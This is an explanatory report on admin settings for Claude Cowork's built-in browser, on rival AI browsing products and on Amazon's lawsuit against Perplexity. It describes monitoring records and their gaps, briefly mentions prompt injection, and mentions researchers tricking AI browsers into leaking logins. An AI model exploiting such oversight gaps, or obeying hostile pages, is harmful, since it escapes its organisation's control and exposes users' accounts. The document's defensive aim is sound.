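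Some organisations have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store their data. Neither Cowork nor Claude in Chrome supports it.

### Current defaults and where to find the settings

The table shows the defaults in late November 2026. The second column gives the page within "Organization settings".

| Setting | Page | Team | Enterprise | HIPAA enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
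| Cowork | Cowork | On | On | Off until an owner turns it on |
| Built-in browser | Capabilities | On | On unless an owner has turned it off | Off until an owner turns it on |
| Import cookies from other browsers | Capabilities | On | On | Off until an owner turns it on |
| Claude in Chrome | Claude in Chrome | On | On unless an owner has turned it off | Off until an owner turns it on |

Anthropic's launch post still lists the built-in browser as off by default for Enterprise, but according to Harmonic that default changed on 10 September, 15 days after the launch. Enterprise users don't get an automatic notice when an owner turns the browser on, so the owner has to tell them, ideally along with the rules for using it.

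The switch for the built-in browser has also moved. The current instructions list it under Capabilities. The launch post listed it on the Cowork page, as Anthropic's article on the Chrome extension still does.

In early October, the setting didn't affect the browser in Claude Code. By late November, turning it off also limited Claude Code's browser in the latest desktop app to local development servers, which are test versions of websites running on a programmer's own computer. An owner who blocks the browser because of invoices could therefore stop programmers from opening online documentation in Claude Code.

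HIPAA-ready organisations can't use the built-in browser for patient data under their Business Associate Agreement, the contract they need before another company handles that data for them. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that the agreement covers Cowork in the desktop app only after the Primary Owner, who has some powers that other owners lack, applies a special HIPAA configuration. That configuration removes the browser, and no setting brings it back. Without the configuration, an owner can turn the browser on, but the agreement doesn't cover Cowork. Harmonic's September guide says the agreement excludes Cowork altogether, which is no longer correct.

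### Cookie import

The setting for cookie import appears under "Built-in browser", and only while that browser is on. Turning import off doesn't delete cookies that people have already imported, which Anthropic says stay until they expire or the user clears the browsing data. A change can take up to an hour to reach a desktop app that is already running, so people may still be able to import cookies during that time. To remove all imported cookies, an owner can turn the setting off, wait an hour, and then ask everyone to clear the browser's data.

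For most organisations, off is the better setting, because every site in the import list starts selected and some employees won't read it.

### Permitted and blocked sites

An owner can make an allowlist of sites that Claude may open, a blocklist of sites it may not, or both. The lists are on the Claude in Chrome page, but they also apply to the built-in browser. An employee's own permissions can't override the blocklist. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and adding sites over time.

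A blocklist is much weaker because the owner has to think of every site that could cause trouble. Harmonic suggests one only for companies that accept more risk. Its list would include financial services, healthcare, cloud administration pages and internal tools, none of which Anthropic blocks by default.

The lists control Claude's access, not the employee's. If somebody types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads, with a banner about the organisation's policy, but Claude's tools don't work on it. Owners who expect a blank screen could think the block has failed.

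The lists also apply only to the two browsers. Claude can still read public pages through web search and web fetch, and exchange data through connectors. The network rules for code execution, a separate setting, don't cover web search, web fetch or Claude in Chrome, and they might not restrict the built-in browser either.

### What an owner can and can't see

The fullest record of how staff use Claude is available only on Enterprise plans, where an organisation's own software can retrieve it through the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, a session record contains the user's prompts, Claude's responses and the content of Claude's calls to web tools and connectors, along with the user's identity and the times. Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* says only the Primary Owner can turn the API on. According to Harmonic,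 the API's activity feed doesn't include anything from before it was turned on, so it is worth turning on before anyone uses the browser.

Harmonic found that the audit log export, a file of events from the organisation's account, contains no Cowork events. A change to the cookie import setting doesn't appear there as its own event either, though the Compliance API records it.

Team and Enterprise owners can also send a live stream of Cowork events to their security software through OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data. The events include each tool Claude used, whether it worked, and whether a person approved the action. They include web addresses only if the IT department sets a policy on each computer that adds the details of tool calls. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says this policy has no effect on tasks started on the web or a phone, or on scheduled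 tasks in the cloud. For those tasks, a Team owner may therefore see that Claude used a tool but not which site it opened.

The stream also raises a privacy question, because it always includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders. A folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" could reveal more than the browser's activity.

As Anthropic describes them, none of these records list the sites where Claude's browser is signed in or the cookies an employee imported. They cover what Claude does, so an owner shouldn't expect to find pages that an employee opened by hand in the panel. Anthropic may keep screenshots from its safety checks, but the Compliance API captures sessions as text.

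Administrators may also have to check the browser's settings by hand. In late October, Anthropic's *Get effective organization settings* listed more than 60 on/off settings that the Compliance API could report, including web search, but not the built-in browser's switch or the permitted and blocked sites.

### The November security controls

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic added several security controls for Enterprise plans. The release note doesn't mention the browser, and the table in Digital Matters' *Claude Enterprise Security Controls* (2026) lists no features specific to it. The defaults, site lists and gaps in the records described above therefore still apply, but three of the new controls could help.

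The most useful setting, which is in beta, blocks personal accounts in the Claude desktop app. Since the built-in browser is part of that app, this makes it harder for staff to avoid the company's rules by switching accounts. Before November, Harmonic recommended having the company's network mark all traffic to Claude with the organisation's identifier. That works for Enterprise but not Team plans, and the network has to decrypt the traffic first.

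The new security centre, also in beta, compares an organisation's settings for chat, Cowork and Claude Code with the ones Anthropic recommends. Owners can't change anything there, and it can't read settings that IT departments apply directly to computers.

Inference hooks, which had been available since August, moved to general release. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) explains that the hooks send prompts and tool results to the organisation's own server, which can block them before they reach Claude. Page contents reach Claude as tool results, so a company could in principle keep any page that shows a bank account number from reaching Claude. The hooks check Claude's input, so they wouldn't directly stop it from typing something into a form.

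### An example: 200 people and ten portals

Suppose a firm of 200 people wants Claude to collect invoices from ten suppliers' portals and do nothing else on the web. Three people in accounts will run the job. The firm wants everyone on one plan, so it needs Enterprise, because Team is limited to 150 people. The firm has no programmers and handles no patient data.

The browser may have been on since September without anyone noticing. The owner therefore starts by turning off cookie import and asks staff to clear any data already in Claude's browser. The other settings follow:

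| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork | Only for a custom role held by the three accounts staff | The built-in browser has no role permission of its own |
| Claude Code | Not granted to anyone | Its browser can open outside sites while the built-in browser is on |
| Built-in browser | On | The portals have no connectors |
| Cookie import | Off | Ten logins by hand are manageable, and an import could bring in email and banking |
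| Claude in Chrome | Off | The accounts staff use Chrome for the firm's bank |
| Allowlist | The ten portals, plus any separate addresses they need for logins or PDFs | Claude has no reason to open anything else |
| Web search and connectors | Withheld from the accounts role | The allowlist doesn't cover them |
| "Automatically approve" mode | Off for the first month | Staff can see what Claude does on each portal before relying on the automated check |
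| Compliance API | On before the first task | The activity feed isn't retroactive |
| Personal accounts in the desktop app | Blocked | A personal account would avoid all of these settings |

These settings limit where Claude can go, but not what it does inside a permitted portal. To limit what it does there, the firm should ask each supplier for a view-only login. A portal that also shows other people's personal data should stay off the list, since Anthropic advises against using the browser for such data.

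An hour after the last change, the owner can test the settings on an accounts computer:

1. Ask Claude to list last month's invoices on one permitted portal. This should work. If the login or a PDF fails, the portal probably uses another address that the allowlist needs.
2. Ask Claude to open a weather site in the built-in browser. It should be unable to.
3. Type the weather site's address into the panel. The page may load, but it should show the policy banner, and Claude should be unable to read it.
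4. Type in the address of the staff member's webmail. A login page should appear. If the inbox opens, an old login is still there.
5. Start a task that opens the browser and look for "Import cookies". The option should be missing.
6. Ask Claude to use Chrome. It should report that Chrome is unavailable.
7. Try to open Cowork from a colleague's account outside the accounts team, then try a personal account in the desktop app. Neither should work.
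8. Retrieve the test session through the Compliance API and look for the portal and the weather site. This shows how much of the browser's activity the firm's records contain.

The second test matters most in this set-up. The site lists are on the Claude in Chrome page, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they still apply to the built-in browser when the extension is off. If Claude can open the weather site, the owner could turn the extension back on for the organisation but keep it off for the accounts role, then test again.

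The firm should repeat the tests every few months, because Anthropic has already changed these settings without mentioning it in the release notes.

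## Where AI companies let their agents browse

An AI agent can work on the web in four places: a browser inside the AI company's own app, an extension in the user's Chrome, a standalone browser built around an AI assistant, and a cloud browser, which runs on the AI company's computers. Anthropic offers an extension and an in-app browser. OpenAI has tried all four.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Examples | Where the browser runs | Whose logins it uses | Works with the computer off? | What the user installs |
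|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension in Chrome | Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT's Chrome extension | User's computer | Those already in the user's Chrome | No | Chrome and the extension |
| Standalone AI browser | Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas until August 2026 | User's computer | Those the user has in that browser | No | A new browser |
| Browser inside the AI app | Claude Cowork, the ChatGPT desktop app | User's computer | Its own | No | The AI company's desktop app |
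| Cloud browser | ChatGPT Work | AI company's computers | Its own, saved in the cloud | Yes | Nothing |

In all of these products, the model that decides where to click runs on the AI company's servers. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Comet runs on the user's computer like any other browser, but when the user gives its assistant a task, the assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Running the browser on the user's own computer therefore doesn't keep pages private from the AI company.

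The arrangements differ in which computer contacts the website. Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example wants the supplier invoices fetched at 6 a.m. on the first of every month, when the laptop is closed. Only a cloud browser can do this. But the suppliers' websites may block it because it connects from a data centre, whereas a browser on the laptop uses the bookkeeper's ordinary connection. A cloud browser also can't normally open a page that works only on the office network.

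A standalone browser requires the biggest change from users, who have to move their everyday browsing into it to get the full benefit. If they do, the agent works in the same browser where they are signed in to their real accounts, much as it would through an extension.

### OpenAI's year with Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025 as a complete browser with ChatGPT built in. New users could import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser. OpenAI argued in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the browser was the right place for an assistant because people's work, tools and context come together there. Anthropic later argued nearly the opposite, that many web tasks don't need the user's browser.

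OpenAI designed Atlas for both a person and an agent to use. Its agent mode, first offered as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, could open tabs and click, but it couldn't download files, run code in the browser or install extensions. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode, which kept it out of their accounts. OpenAI recommended that mode to people who wanted to reduce the risk of prompt injection.

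At launch, OpenAI promised versions of Atlas for Windows, iPhone and Android. In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* still listed only Macs with Apple's own chips in its system requirements. Atlas was also still in beta for companies, and OpenAI advised them to test it with low-risk data. With these limits, few offices could have made it their standard browser.

OpenAI announced the end of Atlas on 9 July 2026 and shut it down on 9 August, less than ten months after the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI was combining ChatGPT, Atlas and its programming agent, Codex, in one desktop app, and had been cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. James Sun of OpenAI said the company had used what it learned from Atlas users in the new app. The article also mentions that researchers had tricked six AI browsers, including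 Atlas, into leaking login details, but doesn't give that as the reason for the closure.

Atlas users had about a month to switch to another browser. Bookmarks didn't transfer automatically, but OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave steps for exporting them and importing them into Chrome. Its advice on logins was confusing, because one part of the page listed options for exporting cookies "where available", while another said users couldn't import cookies or active sessions into another browser. Most users probably had to sign in to their accounts again.

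### What replaced Atlas

OpenAI divided Atlas's work among three tools. One is a browser in the ChatGPT desktop app for macOS and Windows. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes it as having its own browser state, so it doesn't share cookies or logins with Chrome. The user and ChatGPT see the same page, and the user can mark part of it and add a comment asking for a change. Unlike the agent in Atlas, ChatGPT can download files there. Although it sits in a side panel, the browser also supports extensions, autofill and password management, as a full browser does.

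OpenAI also has an extension for tasks that need the user's existing Chrome profile, open tabs or logins. Users can choose between the two by typing "@" in a chat, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. ChatGPT may also suggest Chrome when the user is already signed in to the site there. Anthropic offers almost the same choice in Cowork through the preferred-browser setting.

The remaining tool is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's mode for office tasks. It can keep working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and it stops when it needs an answer, a login or a confirmation. OpenAI includes it in its paid plans except Go, the cheapest one. When the cloud browser launched in July, OpenAI limited it to public pages. It could look for a restaurant table or request a quote through a business's public form, but it stopped at any login page or payment.

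Anthropic introduced an in-app browser somewhat later than OpenAI. The day after the Cowork launch, the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reported the order of the releases and quoted users who wondered why Anthropic was announcing an old feature.

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | OpenAI | Atlas launches on macOS |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Codex gets a built-in browser |
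| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Code's desktop app gets a browser pane |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Work launches, and OpenAI announces the end of Atlas |
| 9 August 2026 | OpenAI | Atlas stops working |
| 25 August 2026 | OpenAI | The cloud browser can sign in to websites |
| 26 August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Cowork gets its built-in browser |

The users had a point about the technology, since Codex had a browser four months before Cowork did. But the browsers in Codex and Claude Code were mainly for programmers to view the websites they were building, while Cowork's browser opens by itself during general office work. Voorhees called it a hybrid because it sits in the desktop app like Codex's browser but does the kind of work OpenAI uses its cloud browser for.

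### Signing in without showing the model the password

On 25 August, the day before Anthropic released Cowork's browser, OpenAI gave the cloud browser a way to sign in. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the process:

1. ChatGPT reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A separate review model checks the request, and where the login details would go, for signs of phishing.
3. The user sees a sign-in form, along with the site's address and a preview of the page. They can inspect the live site before they continue.
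4. The user enters the username, password and any one-time code. The form sends these straight to the cloud browser, and the model doesn't see the username or password.
5. ChatGPT resumes the task in the signed-in session.

OpenAI says it doesn't store the password. It does keep the session, so the user doesn't have to sign in again until the login expires or they clear the cloud browser's cookies in ChatGPT's settings. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* argues that this session is the real risk, since its cookie is enough to open the account. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to a login in Claude's built-in browser. ChatGPT can use its cookie at any time, but Claude's stays on the user's computer, and Claude can't use it while the app is closed.

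OpenAI's form protects against a narrower danger, that the password ends up in a screenshot or a conversation. The phishing check is also useful, since a person approving requests on a phone could easily miss a misspelled address. Neither stops a hostile page from misleading the agent after the login. OpenAI relies on its other safeguards for that, and on asking the user to confirm actions such as bookings and payments.

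Voorhees tried the feature within a day of its release and wrote about it in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. He couldn't get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some sites' security measures blocked the login. On others, ChatGPT asked him to take over, but the interface froze or the login panel never appeared.

He had more success on an iPhone. One site with a simple username and password worked straight away. Apple's dashboard for affiliate links showed CAPTCHAs, so he took control of the browser and solved several before he got in. ChatGPT then collected and analysed the data he wanted. Both logins were also available from his Mac afterwards because they belong to the cloud browser, whereas a login in Claude's browser works on only one computer.

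Voorhees concluded that the idea was better than the implementation. He tried only a few sites on the feature's first full day, so his experience is weak evidence of how it works in December. He also hadn't used Claude's browser, so his test doesn't show which company's browser is more reliable. But the blocked logins may be harder to fix than the frozen screens, because websites decide whether to admit a cloud browser. OpenAI acknowledges that a site may refuse ChatGPT even when the site works normally in the user's own browser.

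OpenAI's cloud browser attaches a digital signature to each request, according to the company's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, so that a website's operator can confirm that the visitor is ChatGPT and let it through. An operator who doesn't want agents can use the same signature to block ChatGPT.

In November OpenAI applied a similar idea to payments. ChatGPT Wallet gives OpenAI's agents, called dots, a substitute for the user's card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The user reviews the shop, the items and the total, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, says the feature is rolling out gradually to adult Pro subscribers in the United States and that some websites may not support purchases by agents.

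### Perplexity's Comet and Google's agent in Chrome

Comet is the best-known standalone AI browser still available. Perplexity, which started with an AI search engine, released it in July 2025 to subscribers on its most expensive plan and made it free that October. People can use Comet as an ordinary browser and give its assistant a task only when they want to. It was still competing with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products in the summer of 2026, and that August a court ruled in its favour on shopping at Amazon.

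Google has built its assistant, Gemini, into Chrome, so Chrome users don't need to install a new browser to use it. In January 2026, Google added auto browse, which lets Gemini click through tasks with several steps, and offered it first to paying subscribers in the United States. The agent works in the person's existing Chrome, with the accounts signed in there, so it has the same convenience as Claude in Chrome and the same exposure if a page misleads it.

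Google owns Chrome, which helps explain why other companies keep changing where their agents browse. To work in the user's everyday browser, another company has to depend on Google's extension system or persuade people to switch to its own browser. OpenAI tried launching a browser and gave up. An in-app browser avoids this problem because the user already has the app, but it starts without the logins and open pages that make Chrome useful.

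### Are AI companies leaving Chrome?

Gizmodo and The Next Web both interpreted the Cowork release as a move against Google. Gizmodo described it as an attempt to push Google out of web browsing, where Google's lead is still secure, and The Next Web discussed it in the context of Europe's efforts to reduce Chrome's dominance. This interpretation has some merit, because when Claude gathers prices from ten suppliers in its own browser, Chrome isn't involved. OpenAI has made the same shift, and both companies now send work to a browser they control unless the user needs something from Chrome.

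But both companies still maintain Chrome extensions and recommend them for work in accounts the user is already signed in to. On a Mac, Claude's built-in browser can also import logins from Chrome, so Chrome is where many users set up the accounts that Claude later uses.

Atlas is the strongest evidence against the claim. OpenAI built it to replace Chrome as people's everyday browser, and when the company closed it, its instructions showed users how to move their bookmarks into Chrome. The browsing tools that OpenAI and Anthropic have built since are for work that people hand over to an agent, rather than for everyday browsing.

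Gizmodo, citing the analytics company Statcounter, reported that Chrome accounted for close to 70% of the world's web traffic in July 2026. Statcounter counts page views from phones and computers on websites that carry its tracking code, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use Chrome or where agents do their work.

It also comes from the month before Cowork had a browser, so it can't show whether the release made any difference. Later figures might not show it either. Many browsers share Chrome's underlying code, and one that doesn't identify itself by name can look like Chrome to a website. If Claude or Comet browsed that way, its visits could add to Chrome's share.

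On this evidence, AI companies are moving delegated tasks out of Chrome but leaving the user's own browsing there. This could still matter to Google, because someone who asks Claude to find a printer may never see a Google results page, whichever browser Claude opens. But the same would happen if Claude used web search without a browser, so the new browser accounts for at most a small part of any effect on Google.

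### The browser choice screen in Europe

The Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on the largest technology platforms, requires some companies to show people a list of browsers and let them choose. The Next Web also pointed out that a browser inside an app never triggers that screen, because the EU hasn't designated Anthropic as a "gatekeeper", its term for a company that the law covers. The article argued that Europe introduced this requirement just as the industry began building browsers that users don't select for themselves.

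Article 6(3) of the Act does apply only to gatekeepers and to their services that the European Commission has listed. But the rule is meant to stop a company that controls an operating system from steering people to its own browser, search engine or assistant, and Anthropic has no operating system. Mozilla doesn't have to show a choice screen when someone opens Firefox either, and few people would call that a loophole.

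The screen also doesn't address the question Cowork raises, because it only sets the device's default browser. Claude's browser doesn't change that default, so a link in the user's email still opens in Chrome or Safari. The choice screens that Apple and Google introduced in 2024 appear on phones and tablets, whereas Claude's built-in browser runs on computers, so even a conventional new browser for the Mac wouldn't have triggered one.

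The argument is stronger for assistants, because as people hand over more of their web tasks, the choice of assistant matters more to them and the choice of browser less. The Act already has a category for virtual assistants, so the Commission could designate Claude or ChatGPT without a new law if the companies were large enough. The Act presumes that a service is important enough to cover if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and it also tests the company's financial size.

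Designation might still not produce a browser choice screen in Cowork, because Article 6(3) only requires a virtual assistant whose maker has no operating system to offer a list of search engines. Another part of the article, which requires gatekeepers to let people easily change default settings that steer them to the gatekeeper's own products, would probably matter more. Cowork already lets users switch from the built-in browser to Chrome, but not to Firefox or Brave, and a regulator could reasonably ask why.

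The Commission also opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has. The proceedings rest on Article 6(7), which is about making products work together, and place no duty on Anthropic. The Next Web instead presents the pressure on Google to admit rival assistants as a result of the choice-screen rule.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

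A company can build a browser for its agent, but websites may not want the agent there. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the most important test so far of whether an agent may act in a user's account when the user agrees but the site objects. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA, the US anti-hacking law, applies to such agents.

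Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products weren't welcome in Amazon's store, but Comet accessed the store anyway. A browser normally sends each website a short text that identifies it, and Amazon wanted Comet to use that text to show when its agent was active. This would have let Amazon block the agent without blocking the human customer, but Perplexity chose not to do it.

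Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

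On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. The federal law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the ruling depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The judges treated Comet's assistant as a tool, which can't itself break the law. They thought Perplexity probably hadn't used that tool to access Amazon's servers, because Comet runs on the customer's computer. The customer's browser requests the page from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send back instructions.

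The judges also worried that if Perplexity were committing a computer crime by helping someone shop, the shopper might be an accomplice. American courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal laws in the accused's favour, and this court didn't believe Congress had meant to make it a crime to use a shopping assistant.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Amazon argued that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option, which could put customers off the store, but the judges found this too speculative. Amazon also raised security, but its expert's statement included only one risk that involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

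*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the ruling clearly, but its opening summary overstates the result by claiming that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws on the facts so far. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether new evidence might show that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's servers. The court also confirmed that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service.

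The reasoning should help a browser such as Claude's, which also runs on the user's computer and contacts websites from there. It may not help a cloud browser. When ChatGPT signs in to a shop through a cloud browser, one of OpenAI's computers requests the pages from the shop's server, so OpenAI couldn't simply repeat Perplexity's argument that its own servers never contact the site. The ruling doesn't address that arrangement, and a court could decide either way.

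Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September. Amazon then filed a new version of its complaint in the district court on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could be important because the ruling relied heavily on how Comet works.

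The previous evening, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. According to Constantin, Amazon is relying on contract law in both disputes, an option the appeals court left open.

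Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is a better argument for requiring agents to identify themselves than for banning them. A shop has good reasons to know when software is placing an order, for example so it can ask the customer to confirm. But a customer who sends an agent to their own account could do the same thing by hand, and Amazon has its own AI shopping products to protect.

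The move to contract law matters to people who use these browsers because they are usually the ones who agreed to the contract. Amazon told Muse's users that the agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A supplier could take the same view of a bookkeeper who sends Claude to its portal, and could suspend the account without going to court. Before making an invoice job a monthly routine, the bookkeeper should check whether the portal's terms ban automated access and, if they do, ask the supplier for permission in writing.
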